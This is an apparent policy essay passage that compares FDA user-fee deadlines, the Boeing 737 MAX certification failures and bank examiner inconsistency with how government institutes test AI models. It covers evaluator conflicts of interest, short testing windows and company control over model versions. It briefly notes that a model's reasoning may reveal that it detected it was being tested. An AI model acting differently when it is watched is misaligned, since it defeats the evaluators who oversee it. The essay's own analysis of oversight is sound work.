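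**Some of an AI evaluator's judgements are hard to check.** Kempf could measure accuracy because loans either default or don't. An AI evaluator's successful attack is also easy to check. A decision to stop searching after a day is much harder to check, as is an opinion that a model's advice on making a pathogen adds little to textbooks. Kempf notes that for many regulators nobody knows the right level of strictness, so an outsider can't easily tell skill from bias. Patent examiners showed favour in judgements of this sort, more through a dozen missing words than through plainly absurd decisions. The equivalent in AI testing would be a report calling a risk "moderate" instead of "high". This condition points clearly towards favours in AI testing.

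The SEC lawyers with the toughest enforcement records went to firms that needed to know how the SEC fights cases. Staff at the British and American institutes can't build such records, because the institutes can't fine companies or take them to court. This weakens the skill hypothesis for managers and policy advisers more than for the people who attack models. The lack of enforcement powers also makes a favour from the staff worth less to a company. The EU AI Office is an exception because it has new powers to fine companies. If it starts using them, its staff will be more like SEC lawyers, and a reputation for toughness may become worth having.

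Analysts' favours appeared shortly before they left, and SEC lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive in their last year, although a comparison of 15 lawyers with their own earlier cases found no difference. An evaluator on a 12-month contract spends the whole job in that last year. Patent examiners' favours were about twice as large when employers were hiring freely, and AI companies' London salaries suggest that they are hiring now.

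On the other hand, the UK institute's evaluators attack models in teams, while patent examiners decide alone. An evaluator who wanted to hide a flaw would have to mislead colleagues who had seen the same output, or persuade them to go along. Teamwork therefore makes it hard to suppress a dramatic finding, but it gives less protection against a mild summary, which one senior person may write, or a decision not to run a test, which produces no output for colleagues to see.

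If evaluators do favour future employers, the effect is probably modest, as it was for patent examiners and credit analysts, and so would be very hard to detect. The lower estimate for patent examiners was a gap of 8.5 percentage points between future employers and other companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size among evaluators, a researcher would need about 440 independent decisions on future employers and another 440 on other companies. An institute that tests a handful of companies' models, in teams, will not produce that many for years.

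## Do industry fees and deadlines change what reviewers catch?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets most of its money for reviewing new medicines from the companies that make them, and in return it has promised them quick decisions. No AI institute has such an arrangement, but the FDA has worked this way for more than thirty years, so researchers have been able to check whether funding and time pressure affect how many dangers reviewers miss.

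### Fees in exchange for speed

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Congress responded that year with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and the FDA commits to deciding at least 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is now six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and ten months for others. For most new drugs the review period starts 60 days after submission, so the median approval takes eight months for priority drugs and 12 months for others.

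In fiscal year 2025, a company paid the FDA $4.3 million to submit a drug application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for each product on the market, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The agency doesn't earn more by approving more drugs, because the law sets the year's total by formula and the FDA divides most of it among the products already on sale. One more approval would slightly lower the annual fee for each product. If the fees distort reviews, they probably do so through the deadlines and through the FDA's need to keep the fee program going.

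That need has grown. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) puts the fees' share of spending on drug review at 7% in 1993 and 75% in 2023. By 2025 it was 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. By law, fees must add to public money, not replace it, but the law enforces this only by requiring the FDA to spend a minimum amount of non-fee money, based on its 1997 spending and adjusted for inflation. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the FDA spent $399 million. Because the minimum rises only with inflation, it couldn't stop taxpayers' share from shrinking as the fees grew.

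The law expires every five years. Before each renewal the FDA negotiates new goals with the industry, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. Patient and consumer groups can comment, but they don't take part in the negotiations as the companies do. At the end of fiscal 2025 the FDA had enough fee money in reserve for about eleven and a half weeks, so a lapse would soon threaten reviewers' salaries.

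The current law runs out on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA published proposed terms for 2028 to 2032, summarized by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The agency must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. An FDA official has said the November midterm elections are unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described the new deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring.

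The proposed terms indicate what the two sides pay attention to. An outside contractor would study first reviews to find ways of reducing avoidable rejections, missed deadlines and extensions, none of which measures whether reviewers missed a danger. The FDA would also keep its commitment to respond within 90 days to 90% of companies' plans for assessing their drug-safety programmes, a safety goal set as a deadline. At a meeting in April, consumer groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to FDA minutes (2026).

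### Approvals just before the deadline

In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. About 14% of them, compared with 3% of other drugs, later left the market for safety reasons or gained a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

FDA economists objected that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted in a 151-page memo that he and his colleagues had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. He released his data and recalculated, finding severe problems in 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the other 226.

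Those percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The gap is still threefold, but with so few drugs, a handful of disputed warnings can change the result substantially, which is why the two sides argued over individual labels.

A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, then in the tenth after the FDA moved it to ten. This bunching did not occur before 1992.

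The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the year, whether the drug had priority status and how many treatments already existed. Carpenter and his colleagues suspect that the harm arises late in the review, when reviewers should be settling the warnings on the label and the plan for managing known risks. If so, some reviewers saw the danger but ran out of time to deal with it properly.

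FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study had left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the missing factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Another possible explanation is that drugs with worrying trial results take longer to review, which makes them more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later. But drugs that overran the deadline should then cause at least as many problems, and Carpenter and his colleagues counted those among the "other" drugs. This supports their case, though the same group also includes easy drugs that the FDA approved early. The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals is very strong. Deadlines plausibly made approvals less safe too, but the evidence for this is weak on its own because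 the result disappears when critics reanalyse the data.

However, a reviewer who is running out of time can also meet the deadline by rejecting the application, which sends the work back to the company. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection often carries much less risk to the agency's reputation than an approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA rejects too many applications that it eventually approves, which delays patients' access to treatment. Time pressure could therefore cause both rushed approvals and needless rejections, but studies of approved drugs can detect only the rushed approvals.

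### What the money bought

One of the main findings in the fees' defence also comes from Carpenter. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff, and the amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. Congress could presumably have achieved much the same speed with tax funding. But the study measured how long reviews took, so it can't show whether the source of the money affects what reviewers catch.

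Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that by speeding up reviews, PDUFA benefited consumers and drug companies by $14 billion to $31 billion in total. They also estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost at most 56,000. They called the latter figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes every safety withdrawal to the law and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

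On these figures, the law saved at least two and a half times as much life as was lost. However, the loss counts only drugs that left the market. Most of the safety problems in the deadline studies were warnings on drugs that stayed on sale, and patients may have been harmed before the warnings appeared, so the true upper bound on the loss could be higher. Philipson and Sun's dollar version of the calculation gives a narrower margin, with gains of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. At the least favourable end of both ranges, the gains exceed the cost by only $1.4 billion.

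Even a large net benefit doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless. The law also brought in more staff, who may account for most of the benefit while the deadlines account for most of the harm. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says fees don't change any safety standard or compel the FDA to take shortcuts. That is true of the written standards, but the deadline studies concern how well hurried reviewers apply them. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen, a long-standing critic of the fees, thought they did affect approvals, but that the laws and attitudes that came with them probably mattered too.

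After the FDA laid off staff in early 2025, BioCentury's *Layoffs, lack of access to journals slow response to Vanda CRL appeal* (2025) expected the agency to put its fee deadlines first, at the expense of work such as advising companies on drugs still in development. In talks to renew the fee program, the industry asked why the FDA was spending more of the fees on pay in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026). Companies that supply 77% of a budget can reasonably ask how the agency spends it, but their questions also put pressure on an agency that needs the industry's agreement every five years.

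### Aducanumab

The best-known recent dispute over the FDA's closeness to a company concerns aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It later analysed more data and concluded that patients on the high dose in one trial had benefited. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted overwhelmingly against treating that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency still approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients.

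Two committees of the House of Representatives reported in December 2022 that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and that the FDA had not kept a full record of its contacts. Staff from the two organisations had worked together on a briefing document for the outside advisers. After nine months of considering aducanumab for ordinary approval, the FDA switched to accelerated approval, a faster route, and finished that review in three weeks. In January 2025 the health department's inspector general reported on 24 drugs that had gone through accelerated approval and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab.

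The FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm on the last day of its review period, which it had already extended by three months. That fits the deadline studies, but the deadline was probably not the main reason for the approval, because patients had few alternatives and patient groups campaigned hard for the drug. The agency worked closely with Biogen, but its statistical reviewers still argued that the evidence was too weak. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

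Frequent contact between an examiner and a company is normal and often useful. The proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 would add new kinds of meetings so that companies can fix factory problems before the FDA makes its decision. AI evaluators also have regular contact with the companies they test. The most worrying problems in the aducanumab review were the missing records and the joint document, which made it hard for the outside advisers to tell the FDA's judgement from Biogen's.

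### Errors people see and errors they don't

The danger discussed so far is that reviewers let too much through, but there are also good reasons to expect them to be too strict. If a reviewer approves a harmful drug, patients fall ill, newspapers report their names and Congress holds hearings, whereas nobody can identify the people who die because she delayed a good one.

Suppose a new drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 500 people before anyone noticed. Six more months of review would reveal the flaw. Approving the drug now leads to an expected 50 deaths (10% of 500). Waiting leads to an expected 450, because in the 90% of cases where the drug is sound, 500 people die during the extra six months. Approving now is far better for the public, but the reviewer may lose her reputation if the flaw kills people, and she will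 never hear about the people who die because of the delay.

Reviewers sometimes get credit for delaying a drug, usually because it was already sold in another country and its harms appeared there. In the early 1960s, the FDA's Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy gave her a medal. A reviewer who approves a heart drug six months early is unlikely to get similar recognition.

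Delay may also discourage drug development. Chorniy and Bailey found that three extra months of review was associated with one fewer drug in development for the same type of illness, though whatever slows reviews for some illnesses may also deter companies from working on them. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* noted that critics had attacked the FDA for being both too fast and too slow, with little evidence on either side, partly because the benefits and harms of faster review are hard to measure.

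PDUFA changed this balance because anyone can see when the FDA misses a deadline, and the agency could lose money for it. A poor decision, as Carpenter and colleagues explain, damages the agency's reputation slowly and uncertainly, if at all. The fees pushed an agency that already had a strong reason to be slow to move faster, and the result may be closer to what patients need than either pressure would produce alone.

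### When the company sets the date

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, take no fees from the companies they test, so no AI company can threaten their payroll by opposing the renewal of a fee program. But evaluators face a harder deadline than drug reviewers, because an AI company chooses its release date and can release a model before they finish. A drug company has to wait for the FDA's decision, even if it comes late.

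Neither institute appears to publish how long it gets with each model. In 2024 the institutes warned in joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that evaluators had worked with limited time and resources. More precise figures come mostly from other testers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its 2023 release and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, received an early version of o3 about three weeks before release and thought the model would probably have performed better if testers had put more effort into drawing out its abilities.

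| Product | Who examined it | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Standard new drug | FDA | Ten-month goal |
| Priority new drug | FDA | Six-month goal |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's testers | Six months |
| o3 (2025) | METR | About three weeks |
| o3 (2025) | Some of OpenAI's testers | Less than a week |
| New models under the June 2026 executive order | US government | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees |
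| Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK institute | None |

These periods aren't strictly comparable, because the FDA spends much of its time reading years of trial results, while AI evaluators run their own tests and can run many at once. But a short window still limits what they find. Suppose a team has a 5% chance each working day of discovering a particular flaw. Its chance of having found the flaw is 23% after one week, 64% after four weeks, and 95% after twelve. A company that allows one week instead of twelve will probably release the model with the flaw still in it, even if every evaluator is honest and competent.

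Deadlines would harm AI testing differently from drug review. Drug reviewers can bunch approvals before a deadline, but the institutes don't approve models, so release dates are more likely to lead to reports that cover fewer risks or reach the company too late to change anything. The drug studies suggest that the last steps suffer most. In AI testing, those steps are agreeing on how serious a flaw is, checking the company's fix and writing the public summary.

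Evaluators can keep testing a model after its release, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can repair a safeguard the same day. A short testing period before release therefore does less damage for such a model than it would for a drug that patients have already taken. It matters much more for models that anyone can download, because the company can't recall the copies.

When AI evaluators miss a danger, the mistake is also less likely to be noticed than at the FDA. Doctors report side effects, and researchers can trace them to a drug. If a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, investigators may never learn which model it was, or that an evaluator stopped testing it too soon. But an evaluator who asks for another month will hear immediately from a company with a launch planned, and perhaps from a minister who wants to stay on good terms with it. A disaster traced to a model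 would be very visible, and many evaluators took the job because they fear one. In an ordinary month, though, the complaints they hear will mostly be about delay.

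## What happens when the company supplies the evidence?

Drug reviewers read a company's trial data and make the decision themselves, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees make many of its decisions. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators then went through an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Their findings are the best evidence on access dependence, a public body's reliance on a company's consent or information, because they show what Boeing knew that the FAA's examiners didn't.

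### How the FAA delegates

An aircraft maker can't sell a new design until the FAA issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the approval works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer writes certification plans that explain how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules.
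2. FAA engineers decide which items to review themselves and which to delegate. They should keep anything new or critical to safety.
3. Employees appointed by the manufacturer check the delegated items and approve them on the FAA's behalf.
4. The FAA reviews some of this work, concentrating on the riskiest items, and issues the certificate.

Boeing paid about 1,500 of these delegates, whom the FAA called authorised representatives, and they answered to Boeing managers. The FAA used to appoint delegates individually and deal with them directly. Between 2005 and 2009, partly because its specialists were getting too many enquiries, it moved to a system in which large manufacturers appoint their own delegates and company managers pass questions to the FAA. An engineer who had worked for Boeing under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood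 if they didn't decide as the FAA would, but that this check had gone.

The FAA can also change which certification tasks it keeps for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### One piece of software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves part of the tail to push the nose down without any action by the pilot. The MAX had two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened in both crashes, more than 20 times in the first.

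| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA engineers certifying the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate agrees | Mostly that description |
| December 2015 | A delegate asks whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS | Nothing |
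| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS work at low speed and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | Nothing, though FAA flight-test staff knew |
| June 2016 | A delegate questions repeated activation, and colleagues decide that it breaks no requirement | Nothing |

Before certification, a manufacturer rates how bad each possible failure would be, and the rating determines the precautions it must take. For example, no single fault may cause a "catastrophic" failure. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", two levels lower, so it didn't have to use both sensors. The rating assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing could argue that the pilot who took more than ten seconds was unusually slow, but unlike most airline pilots, he knew that MCAS existed.

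Pilots didn't know about MCAS because Boeing had removed it from their manual. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to delete it from the manual. In emails released by the House Transportation Committee, he argued that MCAS operated outside normal flying conditions. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

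The FAA originally kept the review of the main safety analysis covering MCAS for its own engineers. Boeing submitted the analysis in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January the FAA rejected a draft of a related analysis because it needed corrections, then let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA also wrote 88 "issue papers" on matters that needed special attention in the MAX, and none was about MCAS.

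### Where the information stopped

Boeing says that it told the FAA about the expanded MCAS on numerous occasions and that FAA staff saw it working in flight tests. According to Courthouse News, the department's inspector general found that Boeing had informed the people involved in flight testing but not the engineers responsible for certification. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the system's increased power. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that information about MCAS had gone to disconnected groups within the FAA, so nobody there could easily assess it as a whole.

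A warning can easily get lost in such a system even when everyone involved is fairly conscientious. To take invented numbers, suppose a delegate has an 80% chance of raising a concern, his colleagues an 80% chance of taking it seriously, his manager an 80% chance of passing it on, and the FAA official who receives it an 80% chance of sending it to the right engineer. The engineer then hears of the concern only 41% of the time.

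It is therefore hard to say how much of the delegates' silence was due to Boeing paying them. The 2013 decision is the clearest example of a commercial motive. The minutes record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", and a delegate approved the plan anyway. In other cases, delegates raised the right concern inside Boeing, accepted a colleague's reassurance and had no duty to tell the FAA. Delegates also knew about the slow test pilot, and one knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor warning that didn't work, but neither fact reached the FAA.

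The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, concluded that "regulatory capture" had left the FAA unable to oversee Boeing properly. They also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. These two disputes are better evidence of capture than MCAS, because the FAA's experts had the information and their managers overruled them. The managers may have had technical reasons for disagreeing. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

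In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA had still badly misunderstood MCAS. It also found that Boeing's system did not make its delegates independent enough. An examiner can therefore miss a fatal flaw even when everyone broadly follows the procedure, if the procedure doesn't require the company to disclose what it knows.

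### What the staff said

Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part. Of those who responded, 39% had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. Boeing's chief executive told the committee that 97% understood how to report pressure, but 29% worried about the consequences of doing so.

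Later surveys asked similar questions. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives Boeing's figure for pressure in 2019 as 40.1%, but Gates's *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* gives it as 44%.

| Survey of Boeing delegates | Replies | Reported pressure or interference | Feared retaliation or other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
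| Boeing, 2016 | More than 520 | 39% | 29% |
| Boeing, 2019 | 60% of about 1,000 | 40% or 44% | 37% |
| FAA, 2021 | A sample | 35% said their environment didn't support independence | Not reported |
| Outside firm hired by Boeing, 2022 | 71% of about 1,000 | 14% | 24% |

The improvement in 2022 is large, but the surveys aren't fully comparable because an outside firm ran the last one and consulted the FAA on the questions. Aviation Week reported that 49% of respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem and 6% thought it was getting worse. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the survey, told Gates that about 20% of staff in any large multinational typically fear retaliation. By that measure 24% looks fairly ordinary for a company, but these employees were doing a regulator's work.

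FAA staff also reported pressure. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed all 7,147 people in the FAA's safety organisation between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 (25%) replied. According to FlightGlobal, 49% of them disagreed that the FAA makes data-driven decisions about safety regardless of external pressure. Among respondents who worked on aircraft certification, 56% thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA delegated inappropriately. However, 71% of all respondents said their immediate manager supported safety.

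Unhappy people may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody who ignored the survey shared the concern about pressure, the 49% would represent about 890 people, or 12% of the whole organisation. Interviews and focus groups supported the figures. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy weapons to a knife fight. Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, responded with plans for a confidential reporting programme (Lincoln Daily News' *FAA employees report industry pressure*).

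### The case for delegation

The FAA didn't have the people to do the work itself. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers, with two technical specialists for each Boeing programme. If each of the 1,500 delegates spent only a fifth of their time on FAA work, replacing them would take 300 engineers, more than twelve times the number in the office. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than any outsider could. The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do it too.

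The safety record was also excellent. Between 2010 and 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, with more than ten million flights a year. The FAA said in 2018 that the death rate had fallen by 95% over 20 years. Two senior House Republicans argued that the FAA had followed the certification process of the time and relied on assumptions that it now had to re-examine (AJOT). A committee of experts set up by the transportation secretary asked a wide range of people whether the MAX would have been safer if it had been treated as a new aircraft instead of an update of a 1967 design. They consistently said no, though a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

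The staffing argument is a strong reason for delegating routine work, but it doesn't explain why the FAA handed over the safety analysis of a new system that could push the nose down. The safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. It counts only deaths on American airlines, so it leaves out everyone who died on the two MAX flights, which Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines operated. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head could still accurately boast of one death in ten years. The FAA had also approved the designs of most aircraft flying in that period before it expanded delegation, and pilot training and air traffic control were improving. There was a warning in 2013, when the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. Accident investigators later found that Boeing's safety assessment hadn't considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission.

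### After the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without the pilot's input. It also restricts what the FAA may delegate, makes it illegal to interfere with delegates, and requires the FAA to assign expert advisers to them. Boeing says that every one of its delegates now has a named contact at the FAA. These changes address the failures over MCAS quite directly, because a worried delegate can now reach the FAA without going through Boeing managers.

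The FAA has also become tougher. It held up deliveries of the 787 for more than a year, and in 2022 it renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years instead of the usual five. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had put undue pressure on delegates at its South Carolina factory. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, told Gates that he had seen more progress in the FAA's culture than in Boeing's. The inspector general's office made 14 recommendations, and its web page lists two as still open. One is that the FAA update its rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, which was central to the MCAS problem.

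On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts, and nobody had recorded the work. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also blamed the FAA's ineffective inspections and audit planning, which had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with its process for removing parts. This was a failure of manufacturing, which the 2020 law did less to change. But the FAA was again relying on company records, and its inspectors couldn't find unrecorded work by reading them.

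Boeing has since regained some of its authority. The FAA had taken over issuing the final certificates for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing the rest. Boeing never lost its power to approve much of its own design work, and in 2025 the FAA renewed its delegation for another three years.

### What an AI company controls

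AI evaluators in Britain and the United States don't delegate in this way, because they issue no approvals that a company employee could sign for them. They run their own tests, but the company still decides much of what they see.

The company chooses which version of the model the evaluators test, and can keep training it after they finish. In April 2025, Meta gave a public chatbot-ranking website a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. No government evaluator was involved, but one could face the same problem.

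The company also chooses the level of access. Evaluators who can only chat with a model learn how it behaves with its safeguards on. A version without safeguards lets them measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards, and a record of the model's reasoning can show whether it detected that it was being tested.

Documents matter most for questions that outside tests can't answer, such as how the company trained the model or what went wrong when the company used it internally. When METR, the non-profit that tested OpenAI's o3, assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's written answers to questions like these. Its evaluators were in much the same position as an FAA engineer reading a Boeing safety analysis. A company can answer every question accurately and still leave out something as important as the ten-second test, if the evaluators don't know to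 ask about it.

Unlike Boeing, an AI company can refuse testing and still release its model. The MAX case therefore shows only how much an examiner with strong legal powers can miss, not whether fear of losing access makes examiners lenient.

Fear of losing access to a company's models could influence even an evaluator with no interest in a job there. Suppose testing a new model usually leads the company to fix three serious flaws, and publishing an embarrassing finding would add ten percentage points to the chance that it withholds its next five models. Publishing would then leave an expected 1.5 more flaws unfixed (10% of 15). An evaluator who cares only about safety might reasonably keep the finding private, even if the company never threatened her. To outsiders, her decision would look the same as one made to please the company.

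These numbers are invented, and the real risk may be much smaller. Companies get free expert testing from the institutes and can cite it in their own reports. Refusing also attracts attention, as Anthropic found when it held back Mythos 5.1. So far, the UK's AI Security Institute has not visibly driven any company away with its findings.

### Which lessons carry over

| | FAA and Boeing | British and American AI institutes |
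|---|---|---|
| Can the examiner keep the product off the market? | Yes | No |
| Can the company refuse examination? | Not if it wants to sell the aircraft | Yes |
| Who does most of the testing the examiner relies on? | The company | The evaluators |
| Who judges how serious a flaw is? | The company first, then the FAA or a delegate | The evaluators, for the flaws they find |
| Does the examiner approve the product? | Yes | No |

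The most important difference is that AI evaluators do their own testing. An FAA engineer who had simulated a failed sensor might have seen what Boeing's pilot saw in 2012. An AI evaluator who breaks a safeguard doesn't need the company to report the weakness, so a company's mistaken view of its own product does less harm.

But running a test isn't enough if the company can influence it. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests and that its officials had coached the pilots. An AI company could similarly tell evaluators which kinds of attack are worth trying. Its advice might save them days of work, but could also steer them away from a weakness the company doesn't want them to find.

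FAA engineers formed their view of MCAS when it was a weak system, and in March 2016 Boeing made it about four times as powerful. An AI company can make test results out of date in the same way if it keeps training a model after the tests. Evaluators could guard against this with little effort by asking the company to confirm that the released model is the one they examined and to report any later changes.

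The FAA's internal confusion is also relevant to AI testing, especially in Washington, where several agencies now handle it. If one office knows about a model's dangerous ability but the office advising on its release doesn't, the government has learned less than it appears to have. The staffing lesson applies more to the American institute than to the UK one, which is much larger and generously staffed compared with the FAA's 24 engineers for all of Boeing.

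The surveys of Boeing's delegates have little bearing on evaluators, who don't work for the companies they test. They are more relevant to the safety staff inside AI companies, who write much of what the public reads about a model and depend on the company for their pay. The EU AI Office has legal powers, so its position is more like the FAA's. The FAA could demand documents from Boeing, but it never saw the 2012 test result because it didn't know to ask for it.

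## Does political pressure change what examiners find?

FAA engineers missed the danger of MCAS mainly because the right facts never reached them. An examiner who has the facts can still act slowly or describe a problem mildly, perhaps because the politicians above her prefer that. Political influence of this kind is hard to test for, because agencies that answer to different politicians usually examine different things. American banking is an exception, because state and federal examiners take turns examining the same banks under the same rules.

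### Same banks, different employers

State governments license most American banks. Each of these banks answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve (the Fed) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns examining healthy banks every 12 or 18 months. After each exam, they rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, ability to meet withdrawals and exposure to market changes.

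*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave banks between 1996 and 2010. A bank can't choose who examines it next, and there is no reason for federal exams to fall in its bad years more often than state exams do. If ratings regularly get worse after federal exams and better after state ones, the difference must come from the examiners.

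Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. At banks supervised by the Fed, they made 73% of the downgrades. Most visits left ratings unchanged, but after a bank's first federal visit, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about seven per 100 banks. At the next state visit, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about five per 100, so state examiners reversed much of the federal downgrading. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves examiners the most discretion.

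The evidence suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. Banks' lending grew no more slowly after federal visits, and states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. A bank was 40% more likely to end up in serious trouble if its federal and state ratings had differed by one standard deviation more than usual. However, lenient states may differ from strict ones in other ways, and *Inconsistent Regulators* claims only, in its published abstract, that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

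### Why state examiners were softer

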